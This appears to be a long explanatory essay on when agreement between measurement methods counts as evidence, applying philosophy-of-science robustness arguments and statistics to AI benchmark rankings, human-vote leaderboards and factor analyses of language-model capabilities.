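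Suppose one method has detected some quantity, and we try two more. Each of them will match the first with probability 0.8 if the quantity is real and 0.1 if it is not. If the methods are independent and both match, the last ratio is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.1} = 64.$$

The evidence is 64 times as likely if the quantity is real as it is if the quantity is not. Someone who started with odds of 10 to 1 against the quantity being real would now be about 86% sure that it is.

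Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that all three methods share a bias that forces them to agree whether or not the quantity is real. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.64}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.748}{0.307} \approx 2.4.$$

The same sceptic would end up only about 20% sure that the capability is real. The results are the same as before, but a shared bias would also produce them, and the sceptic should now think such a bias is about 86% likely.

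More matches do not repair the damage. The next table gives the ratio in favour of reality for different chances of a shared bias.

| Chance of a shared bias | Two matches out of two | Ten matches out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | about 1 billion |
| 1% | 32 | 12 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Once the chance of a shared bias is above roughly 0.2%, ten matches are weaker evidence here than two. Each method misses a real quantity 20% of the time, so ten methods without a shared bias would all match only about 11% of the time, which makes perfect agreement suspicious. Eight matches out of ten would be far better evidence, favouring a real quantity by about 800,000 to 1, because a bias that forces agreement would have prevented the two misses. In practice, shared biases usually push results together without forcing them to match, so the effect is less extreme.

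The 0.1 in the example, which is the chance of a match when there is nothing to find, also matters a lot, and it depends on how demanding the match is. Two benchmarks that rank only two models will agree half the time by luck, so their agreement can never favour a real capability by more than 2 to 1. Two measurements of a number that could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude will hardly ever agree by luck. Agreement in value can therefore be much stronger evidence than agreement in order, provided that the methods do not share an error.

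### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that independence is the wrong thing to look for. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, he tried pollen from other plants and then powdered minerals. These experiments were not independent in Wimsatt's sense. They had nearly everything in common, including the water and the way the grains were suspended, and any of these shared conditions could have misled Brown every time. If he had learned that one experiment was unreliable, he would have had good reason to distrust the others. The experiments were still worth doing, because the other pollens showed that the motion did not come from the odd shape of the first one, and the minerals showed that it did not come from a vital force in living matter.

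On Schupbach's account, a new method helps when it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement. We should expect its result to match the earlier ones if the favoured hypothesis is true, and to differ if the rival is true. A match then counts against the rival and supports the favoured hypothesis. The amount of support depends on how plausible the rival was beforehand and how well it explained the earlier results. Ruling out an explanation that nobody believed adds almost no support, however different the new method looks.

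The earlier example starts with even odds that the quantity is real and a 0.3 chance of shared bias. After two matches, the probability that the quantity is real is 71%. Nearly all of the remaining 29% is the probability that the quantity is not real and the bias produced the agreement. If a third method also matches but is open to the same bias, the probability that the quantity is real drops slightly, to 69%. If the third method is no more accurate but cannot have the bias, the probability rises to 95%, even though either method would look equally impressive in a list of confirmations.

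Schupbach's calculation assumes that a match is almost certain if the favoured hypothesis is true and almost impossible if the rival is. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, objects that we could be so sure of a match only if the new experiment were nearly the same as the old ones, with changes we already expected not to matter. That is a fair criticism of the formal version, but the idea doesn't need such extreme probabilities. The increase from 71% to 95% required probabilities of only 0.8 and 0.1.

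Schupbach also allows for rivals that could be true at the same time as the favoured hypothesis. This is the usual situation with AI models. A model may have seen some of the answers to a test and also be good at the subject. Evidence of a leak therefore makes a high score weak evidence of the skill, since the leak would explain the score anyway, but it does not show that the skill is missing. A high score on a new test written after the model's training restores some of the support. By Schupbach's standard, it is no drawback if the new test is very similar to the old one in every other way.

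This approach can only rule out explanations that people have thought of. Before Wade's experiments, biologists could have built a thirteenth model of group selection to check whichever assumption worried them, but it would probably have contained the same assumptions that nobody worried about. Independence helps here because methods with very little in common are unlikely to share an error, even one that nobody has thought of. The two ideas therefore work best together, with a targeted test for the suspected biases and a very different method to protect against the others.

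### Varying the measurement or varying the analysis

Researchers call several kinds of result "robust", but these don't all support the same conclusion. In *Some varieties of robustness*, Woodward (2006) distinguishes the robustness of measurements, such as Perrin's, from the robustness of inferences. An inference is robust if analysing the same data with different statistical assumptions leads to the same conclusion. Woodward warns that people who confuse these kinds of robustness can apply an argument for one kind to another, where it doesn't hold.

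For example, ten analysts could fit different curves to the same METR results and all get a time horizon of about two hours. Their agreement would show that the answer does not depend much on the choice of curve. But if the human completion times in the data were three times too long, all ten answers would be about three times too long as well. A second team could expose this error by timing new people on new tasks, but not by reanalyzing the old data. In the Bayesian example's terms, errors in the data are a bias shared by all the analyses, and the chance of such a bias is rarely small.

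Leading economics journals expect authors to show that their results hold up under other model specifications. *When should meta-regressions be robust?* points out that even a correct statistical model can fail such a test. Leaving out a relevant variable biases the result, and adding irrelevant ones makes it less precise, so replacing a good model with a bad one can change a good estimate. If two analyses of the same data disagree, it may be enough to find out which is better.

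Agreement between theoretical models, such as models of group selection, is a different kind, which Woodward calls the robustness of derivations. Critics such as the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober have long doubted that it can confirm anything about the world, since deriving a result from several models adds no new observations. Lehtinen accepts that it provides no direct empirical support, but notes that experiments are in a better position because their results are observations. Item response models that rank AI systems combine observation and derivation. The scores are observations, but if two such models use the same scores, they mainly show that two analyses agree.

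### Disagreement and the problem of independence

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, accepts that agreement between independent methods is good evidence and that Perrin's argument was convincing, but he argues that scientists seldom have such evidence. They often lack several methods for the same question, because people usually invent a new technique to study something the old ones could not. When they do have several, it is hard to say what makes methods independent or to know whether theirs are. Scientists often calibrate a new technique against an established one, which guarantees some agreement.

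More often, Stegenga thinks, the methods disagree. His example is how influenza spreads. Doctors with years of clinical experience thought it spread by contact and large droplets, because outbreaks did not spread over long distances and staff rarely caught it unless they cared for patients at close range. Virologists and occupational health experts thought it could travel through the air. They cited a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger infected many others, experiments from the 1960s in which prisoners breathed the virus through filters, and mathematical models of sneezes. The answer determined whether hospitals needed cheap surgical masks or expensive fitted ones. In 2007 the British health department appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how it had weighed that evidence.

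In principle, Bayes' rule can combine conflicting results. In the Bayesian example, each match multiplies the odds by 8 and each miss multiplies them by about 0.22, so two matches and two misses favour the capability being real by about 3 to 1. But this calculation requires probabilities, and nobody knows how likely the aeroplane outbreak would have been if influenza spread only by contact. Stegenga adds that results from very different methods may not be about the same quantity without further assumptions to connect them. This problem is somewhat smaller for AI evaluators when they compare rankings, because any two benchmarks that have tested the same models can be compared by how they rank them. Comparing a time horizon with a score on an index takes more assumptions.

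Stegenga also suspects that agreement looks more common than it is, because philosophers mostly read histories of successful science. The same can happen on a smaller scale when people report only the methods that worked. Suppose two independent methods matched and eight others did not, but people mentioned only the two that matched. A reader would think the evidence favoured the capability being real by 64 to 1, when the full record counted against it by about 2,600 to 1.

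All this limits how often the argument applies, but it does not show that the argument fails when methods agree. Conflicts between methods are also informative, because they show that at least one method has an unknown error or that the methods measure different things. Stegenga therefore goes too far in saying that robustness is "worse than useless" when methods conflict. Wimsatt's procedure includes explaining such conflicts, and a successful explanation improves the instruments. Wade found the flaws in the models of group selection only because the results of his beetle experiments contradicted them.

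### The mesosome

The case philosophers have argued about most is the mesosome, a bag-shaped membrane that biologists saw inside bacteria in early electron micrographs. Biologists now regard it as an artefact of how they prepared the cells. In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued that several different preparation methods had shown mesosomes, and that biologists had used this variety to argue that the structures were real. Stegenga takes the case as proof that agreement between methods can support a false conclusion.

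Sylvia Culp replied in 1994 that the mesosome case was instead a success for the method. As Schupbach summarises her argument, whether mesosomes appeared depended on how the experimenters had prepared the sample. They were therefore not robust, and this was how biologists came to recognise them as artefacts.

The two readings are compatible if biologists had agreement among the first few preparations and lost it when they tried others. The criterion would then have given the wrong answer at first and the right answer later. Culp's reply defends the criterion as a way of finding errors eventually, but it is little help to someone who has to decide early, with only the first few methods. Schupbach's account better explains what was missing at that stage. The obvious rival explanation was that preparing the cells created the structure, and using many preparations does not rule this out if they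 all contain the step responsible. Biologists needed a preparation without that step, which would have been more informative than several with it.

### One reliable method or several weak ones

Hudson, who holds that Perrin trusted one method and calibrated the others against it, draws a third lesson from the mesosome. He thinks the biologists relied on the procedures they considered most reliable rather than trying to multiply methods. He sees the same pattern in searches for a candidate dark matter particle. One group, DAMA, reported a signal and several others found nothing, and each defended its own experiment without appealing to agreement with other groups. According to Lisciandra (2014), in *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning*, Hudson makes the general case in his book *Seeing Things*, using episodes from physics and biology, and also argues that attempts to formalise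 the argument from agreement have failed.

Hudson is right that one reliable method can provide stronger evidence than several less reliable ones. If a method detects a real quantity 99% of the time and gives a false detection 1% of the time, a detection favours the quantity being real by 99 to 1, compared with 64 to 1 from the two matches. Using one method also avoids having to show that two sets of errors are unrelated. Karaca (2022) argues in *Two senses of experimental robustness* that agreement between results is valuable only if each procedure keeps working properly when its inputs vary. If a benchmark's scores vary widely between runs, its occasional agreement with another benchmark is weak evidence.

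It is hard to find out that a method has a 1% error rate. The sociologist Harry Collins described the problem as circular, because we judge results by whether the instrument works and judge whether the instrument works by its results. Culp's solution is to check whether other techniques give the same result. One alternative is to test the instrument on samples whose contents are already known, but somebody must have established those contents by another method. Even Perrin's height experiment got part of its authority from a comparison with the kinetic theory of gases.

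Hudson's view is at best partly right as a description of what scientists do. *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012) describes reviewers who hold up a paper until its authors confirm the result in a second way. This request can be reasonable even when the first method is excellent, because repeating that method would not remove a systematic error. Researchers who measure AI capabilities cannot yet choose between one excellent test and several weaker ones, because nobody has a test with a known error rate of 1%.

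## Comparisons of model rankings across benchmarks and leaderboards

Agreement between rankings is the easiest kind of agreement to check, because it only requires two tests to have results for some of the same models. Epoch AI checked it for the benchmarks in its public database. Few people run old models on new benchmarks, so the database has many gaps, and Epoch AI kept only a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. It reports 17 benchmarks in its summary but 15 in its description of the analysis. It then calculated Spearman's rho for each pair, using ranks rather than raw scores because benchmarks saturate at different times, so even two good tests of the same thing won't have linearly related scores.

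The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this is decent evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common, though it may not be a single capability, and weak evidence that mathematics and coding are separate capabilities.

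*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger sample of 421 models and 12 benchmarks. The mean correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively. Four of the benchmarks test economically useful work, such as customer service for a bank, and they correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another.

*One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) presents a similar level of agreement as a problem. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the average Kendall's tau was 0.52, which the post calls modest at best. But tau is usually lower than rho on the same data. If scores are normally distributed, a rho of 0.73 corresponds to a tau of about 0.54, so the two studies found nearly the same level of agreement. A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order and 24%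 in opposite orders. Whether that is good depends on which pairs the benchmarks order differently.

### Models released years apart

Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend heavily on the range of models compared. METR's time horizons, one of the benchmarks in the set, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Some of the correlations also come from very few models. With five models, random rankings give values of rho with a standard deviation of 0.5.

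A simple example shows how large the effect of the range can be. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks is its ability $A$ plus some noise, and the noise on one benchmark is independent of the noise on the other:

$$X = A + E_1, \qquad Y = A + E_2.$$

If both noise terms have the same variance, the correlation between the two benchmarks is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{var}(A)}{\operatorname{var}(A) + \operatorname{var}(E)}.$$

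Let the variance of ability be 1 among all the models of the past several years. A correlation of 0.73 then requires a noise variance of 0.37. Now compare only current models, and suppose their abilities spread 30% as widely. The variance of ability falls to 0.3² = 0.09, but the noise stays the same, so the correlation is

$$r = \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.37} \approx 0.20.$$

If scores are normally distributed, the two benchmarks would rank 76% of model pairs in the same order over the full range, but only 56% among the current models, compared with 50% by chance.

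A low correlation among current models is poor evidence that two benchmarks measure different things. A high correlation across several years is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any two things that rose steadily over those years will correlate. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a capability scale built from many benchmarks correlates with release date at 0.88 across 757 models. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's study had a median correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses those same benchmarks as inputs. Release date therefore orders models about as well as a typical benchmark does, even though it doesn't measure capability.

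The choice of models can even reverse the sign of a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026) compares MATH, a set of competition problems, with MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. In a curated set of 188 models, the two benchmarks correlated at −0.64, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Across the full leaderboard of 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5. Noise can't explain the reversal, since narrowing the range in the example above moves the correlation towards zero but never past it. *BenchScope* attributes the reversal mostly to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups. Controlling for size reduced the correlation on the full leaderboard to 0.32. Part of the agreement between MATH and MuSR therefore came from larger models doing better at both, although all 15 pairs of benchmarks in that analysis still correlated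 positively.

### Benchmark agreement testing

Developers often validate a new benchmark by comparing its model rankings with those of an established one. High agreement can show that a new or cheaper benchmark measures the same thing, while low agreement can support a claim that it measures something new. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) called this practice benchmark agreement testing. They examined over 50 benchmarks, with results up to January 2024, and found that developers could get quite different answers depending on testing choices that few people had justified.

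Measured agreement depends partly on the reference benchmark. AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge grades answers to instructions, agreed closely with the human votes on Chatbot Arena but only moderately with MT-Bench, though people use all three to measure much the same thing. Agreement also depends on which models are compared. Kendall's tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 as the number of models varied. Benchmarks agreed less on models with neighbouring ranks than on models drawn at random from the whole list, as expected when the models span a narrower range of ability. The top three models were almost never the same across benchmarks.

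The choice of statistic also affects whether agreement counts as high. Researchers tend to call agreement "high" when it passes some threshold, and some have used the same threshold for Kendall's tau, which compares ranks, and Pearson's correlation, which compares scores. Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson's correlation was consistently higher. In the example above, Pearson's correlation is 0.73 but tau is only 0.52, so a pair of benchmarks could pass a threshold of 0.7 with Pearson's correlation and fail it with tau.

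Perlitz and colleagues advise comparing a new benchmark with an average of several established ones, using at least ten models chosen at random, and judging the result against how well other benchmarks agree with the same average. Averaging makes the measured agreement more stable but also higher. In the example, one benchmark correlates with another at 0.73, but it would correlate with the average of a great many at √0.73, or 0.85, because their noise would cancel. Choosing models at random also has a drawback for anyone interested in the best ones, since a random sample will usually contain models of very different quality. Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting agreement for small groups of neighbouring models, which is probably the most useful part of their advice.

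Even tests of the same subject don't always agree closely. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found high correlations among most of its mathematics benchmarks, but AIME 2024 had a tau of only about 0.62 to 0.71 with the others. The paper attributes this to the exam's unusual difficulty. The exam's length may also contribute, since it has only 30 questions and a single lucky answer can raise a model's score by more than three percentage points.

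Developers also differ in how much they train their models on questions like those in a benchmark. One may use thousands of such questions and another none. *One Simple Fix* trains every model on the same relevant examples before testing it, and the rankings then agree much better. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets a similar result without any training data, by adapting each model during the test. GSM8K and MathQA, two benchmarks of mathematical word problems, ranked models quite differently before this step and much more similarly after it. GSM8K and a variant of it agreed both before and after.

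This is good evidence that some disagreement between benchmarks comes from familiarity with the format rather than from differences in skill. But a ranking after training shows which model would be best with that training, and someone who plans to use the models without further training may care more about the original ranking.

### Small gaps between models

Leaderboards often separate models by less than one percentage point. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much these small gaps depend on the choice of questions. Some questions favour one family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, over others of the same overall ability. Psychologists call this differential item functioning (DIF) when they find it in exams. Zheng and Yang kept the half of each benchmark's questions with the least DIF, reweighted them to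 preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. They chose the questions using models from one group of developers and ranked models from another group, so the ranked models did not influence the choice.

Any shorter test will change some rankings, so they also drew 1,000 random sets of questions with the same length and mix. A near tie is a pair of models from different families within one point of each other. The last two columns below give the share of near ties that changed order.

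| Benchmark | Tau between full and filtered rankings | Near ties reversed, filtered questions | Near ties reversed, random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Removing the questions that favoured particular model families barely changed the overall rankings. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families switched order. But on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the original order of two nearly tied models predicted their new order hardly better than chance. WinoGrande was the only one of the five benchmarks where removing these questions disrupted the order no more than removing questions at random. It is also the shortest, with about 1,300 questions,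 so its near ties were unstable anyway.

No family gained consistently from the filtering. Zheng and Yang found that the order of two close models often depends on a choice of questions that could reasonably have been different. They do not claim that the filtered tests are better, and a question that favours one family may be testing a real skill. The values of tau are also higher than two benchmarks with no questions in common would usually produce, because every question in the filtered test comes from the full one.

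Running a full benchmark can be expensive, so several groups have proposed micro-benchmarks, which are small selections of questions meant to reproduce the full ranking. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how far apart two models must score on the full benchmark for a micro-benchmark to put them in the same order at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, no selection method could do this for models less than 3.5 points apart, and none ordered models two points apart correctly more than 65% of the time. Reliably ordering models about two points apart took roughly 250 questions, and with that many, random selection worked about as well as the special methods.

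Rank correlation reveals little about how small a gap between models a test can detect. With ten questions, the best method Yauney and colleagues tested had a tau of 0.73 with the full ranking on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Yet the smallest gap it could reliably detect was six points on both. Among the hundreds of models in the study, scores on MMLU-Pro ranged from 10% to 59%, so a large share of pairs were easy to order. But among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of pairs were within five points of each other, and a test of 25 questions could not reliably order those pairs.

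### Votes and scored tests

Asking people which answers they prefer is a more independent check than the comparisons above, which all set one scored test against another. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor asks a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. The capability scale in *The Price of Intelligence* correlates with LMArena's ranking at 0.70 across 69 models (the paper reports −0.70 because rank one is the best). This agreement is about as strong as that between two ordinary benchmarks, though the spread of capability among the 69 models may differ from that in Epoch AI's study.

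Tests in which an AI judge grades open-ended answers can agree much more closely with Chatbot Arena. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports a rho of around 0.95 between the best of these tests and Chatbot Arena. It also found that the Arena-Hard questions, which come from prompts written by members of the public, always gave higher agreement than the older AlpacaEval set. A test that resembles the Chatbot Arena vote, both in its questions and in asking which answer is better, should agree with the vote, but that similarity also makes it a less independent check.

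The agreement is also not guaranteed. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studies a common shortcut, in which the judge compares every model with a single "anchor" model instead of comparing all pairs. The resulting rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with the ranking from all pairs, but only 0.48 with the human ranking. The first figure compares two ways of using an AI judge, so a bias in the judge would affect both rankings. The second better indicates how well the judge stands in for people, and it is far below 0.95 even after allowing for the difference between tau and rho.

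In *RSI Arena* (October 2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a model from the same base model over six days. The resulting models had the same size, starting point and practically the same date, which removes several of the usual complications. The researchers tested the models on 20 benchmarks and held a blind vote like LMArena's. To combine the benchmarks, they measured how far each model had moved from the base model's score towards that of NVIDIA's own finished version, and took the median over 12 benchmarks.

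This measure correlated with the human ratings at 0.73. With ten models, a correlation above about 0.65 is unlikely to arise by chance, so the agreement between tests and people does not come only from newer and larger models doing better at everything. However, the ten models varied a lot in quality, with the best having covered 76% of the distance to NVIDIA's version and the worst 32%.

Individual benchmarks varied much more in how well they correlated with the votes. WildBench, in which an AI judge grades chat answers, correlated at 0.95, and GPQA, a set of science questions, at 0.77. Two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 and HMMT, correlated at 0.10 and −0.30. The model with the best AIME score came eighth of ten in the vote. It had learned to reason at length, which helps with competition problems, but in 8.6% of its answers the reasoning used up the available space and the system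 had to prompt it for a final answer. Some scores also reflected formatting more than knowledge. One model got 2.3% on GPQA because it left out the required final line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers.

People's votes are biased even when no developer has tuned a model to win them. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, and models' typical answer length correlated with their ratings at 0.78, slightly more strongly than the benchmarks did. After Huang and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the correlation with the benchmarks barely changed, at 0.72, which counts against the idea that a preference for long answers had produced it. But the adjusted ratings still correlated with length at 0.72, so either the adjustment was incomplete or the better models did write longer answers.

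The agents then had three more days to improve their models, this time with the votes their own models had received. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's version in human ratings. Although ratings and benchmarks agreed on the models' standing at a single point in time, the changes in ratings had no clear relation to the changes on benchmarks (a rho of −0.19). If the same capability lay behind both, an improvement in one should usually have come with an improvement in the other. The test is weak, because most of the benchmark changes were small and noise could easily have hidden a connection.

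*Copilot Arena* (2025) found less agreement when it collected votes from programmers. Its ranking correlated with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking at 0.62 and with most scored coding benchmarks at 0.1 or less. It concludes that human feedback measures something the scored benchmarks do not. That may be true, but its leaderboard had only ten models, and by the threshold in *RSI Arena* even a correlation of 0.62 could be due to chance.

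### The leading models

Studies of the strongest models can rank only a few models. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, ranked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and three leading open-weight models by how well they played 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain related words. They compared the English results with four other rankings of the same five models.

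| Compared with | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (human votes) | 0.60 | 8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.40 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.20 | 6 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 0.00 | 5 |

Hakimov and colleagues note that agreement falls as the tests move further from conversation, which they would expect if the games measure something the other tests do not. They also say that five models are too few for statistical significance. A random ranking would reach a tau of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time. Much of the disagreement comes from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which was third in the games and 91st on LMArena. If it was the lowest of the five there, it accounts for both of the reversed pairs. It scored 68.2 in the games, only slightly above the 65.6 and 64.8 of the two models behind it, and each model played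 only once in each language. The games may therefore measure a different skill, or the tests may measure much the same thing with too much noise to order three similar models, and the results fit both explanations equally well.

Agreement on rank order is thus reliable for models that differ a lot, whether they are years apart, one is much larger, or one developer trained its model much better. It becomes unreliable when scores differ by only a few percentage points, as those of leading models often do. Even then, two benchmarks that agree are better evidence than one alone. In the example with two noisy benchmarks, a single benchmark ranks the more capable of two randomly chosen models higher 83% of the time when the models are drawn from the full range of years, and when both benchmarks agree, they are right 93% of the time. Among current models, whose abilities spread 30% as widely, those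 figures fall to 65% and 76%.

The variance of ability among the current models is only 0.09 of what it was, so the variance of the noise has to shrink by the same factor. Averaging about eleven benchmarks would achieve this, but only if their errors were independent.

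## Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Scores on different benchmarks nearly always correlate positively, whatever the subject, but this doesn't mean that the benchmarks all measure one thing. Factor analysis is the standard way to estimate how many latent factors would produce these correlations and how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. The method goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He attributed this to general intelligence, or *g*, and psychologists still disagree about what *g* is.

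### From correlations to factors

Suppose many AI models have taken two mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks, with these correlations:

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maths 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coding 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

A benchmark's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on a factor. If the benchmarks share only one factor, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. The best single factor here has a loading of 0.77 on all four benchmarks, which predicts a correlation of 0.6 for every pair. The actual correlations are higher for pairs on the same subject and lower for the other pairs.

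Two uncorrelated factors fit exactly. Let every benchmark load 0.806 on the first factor, and let the mathematics benchmarks load 0.387 on the second and the coding benchmarks −0.387. The predicted correlations are

$$0.806^2 + 0.387^2 = 0.80 \quad\text{(same subject)}, \qquad 0.806^2 - 0.387^2 = 0.50 \quad\text{(different subjects)}.$$

The two factors account for 80% of each benchmark's variance, and the other 20% is noise or specific to that benchmark. Different loadings can predict exactly the same correlations, so the factors can be interpreted in more than one way. With the original loadings, the first factor is naturally read as a general ability and the second as a leaning towards mathematics or coding. An equally good solution has a mathematics factor, on which the mathematics benchmarks load 0.844 and the coding benchmarks 0.296, and a coding factor with those loadings reversed.

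Switching between such solutions is called rotation, because it amounts to turning the axes of a graph without moving the points. Researchers usually pick a rotation in which each benchmark loads heavily on few factors, because those factors are easier to name. In the first solution above, the general factor accounts for 81% of the variance the benchmarks share. The second solution has no general factor, and the mathematics and coding factors each account for half of the shared variance. We can't determine from the correlations which description is right.

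Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis but has no error term, so it summarises each benchmark's noise along with everything else. It finds the weighted average of the scores that varies most from model to model, then the next such average that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variances of these averages, called eigenvalues, are 2.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 in the example. They add up to four because each benchmark contributes a variance of one. The method would find a first component even in four completely unrelated benchmarks, which have no common factor.

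Many researchers use eigenvalues to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps one factor for each eigenvalue above 1. In the example, it would keep one factor, although a one-factor model does not fit. Horn's parallel analysis keeps the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data with the same number of models and benchmarks.

"Variance explained" depends on the method used and on whether it is calculated from total or shared variance. In the example, the first principal component explains 70% of the total variance, and the unrotated first factor explains 65% of the total variance or 81% of the shared variance.

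### One factor or eight

Kearns describes three early studies of language models. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues kept three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found one factor on which every benchmark loaded heavily. That same year, Ruan and colleagues used principal components to predict how models would perform on new tasks.

Later studies disagree just as much about the number of factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues kept eight in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025). Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh kept one in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), as did Krakauer in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Kearns kept five in a much larger sample of models, all tested on parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning tasks.

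| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Method | Factors kept | Variance explained by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | Factor analysis | 3 | 33% of shared |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | 2, one of them general | 66% of total |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Principal components | 3 | about 80% of total |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis | 8 | (at least 85% for all eight) |
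| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | 5 | 72% of shared |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 1 | 75% of total |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 1 | 90% of total |

Some of the disagreement comes from different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance, which can bring in small factors. Researchers also have considerable room for judgement. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance in its data and calls this consistent with a single general ability, but it uses three factors, the most that parallel analysis supports.

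The choice of tasks matters too. Haznitrama and colleagues selected ten benchmarks widely used to measure a model's general intelligence, and all ten had loadings above 0.76. Maimon and colleagues used 44 tasks, ranging from classifying film reviews to summarising news and answering medical questions. They also required their factors to be uncorrelated. Rotating uncorrelated factors to make each one specific can hide a general ability, as in the example.

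The one-factor and eight-factor results may therefore both be right about their own data. The eight skills are less well supported as a list of what models can do. Two language models suggested the skills' names after seeing summaries of the tasks that load most heavily on each factor. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, has its highest loading on a factor named for entailment and bias. No task loads above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgement.

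Maimon and colleagues compared their factors with Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on human votes. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores from their factor analysis correlated with the ratings at 0.73, against 0.28 for the average of the principal components. They take this as support for factor analysis over principal components. However, the plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly with the ratings than either, at about 0.86.

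### Model size as an explanation

Unlike people who take intelligence tests, the language models in these studies differ enormously in size. Kearns's data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of downloadable models, and include models with fewer than one billion parameters and others with more than 140 billion. Larger models tend to do better at most things, so Kearns suspects that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for parameter count.

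An ordinary factor analysis of Kearns's data gives some support to this. The analysis did not include model size, but its largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. The earlier studies had similar results. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the comprehension factor correlated with the logarithm of size at 0.70, so size accounted for about half of the factor's variance. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size accounted for a quarter of the variance in the general factor.

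Kearns proposes a correction with two parts. One part deals with the limits on scores. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test gets a score of $c$ (one half if there are two options), and no model can score above 1, so scores can't rise in a straight line as ability grows. Kearns converts each score $b$ to

$$b' = \log \frac{b - c}{1 - b},$$

apart from a constant and a scale factor, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom. The other part lets size influence the factors directly. A model with $n$ parameters has factor values

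$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon,$$

where $w$ holds a separate effect of size for each factor, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever size does not explain. Kearns calls the result the structured capabilities model.

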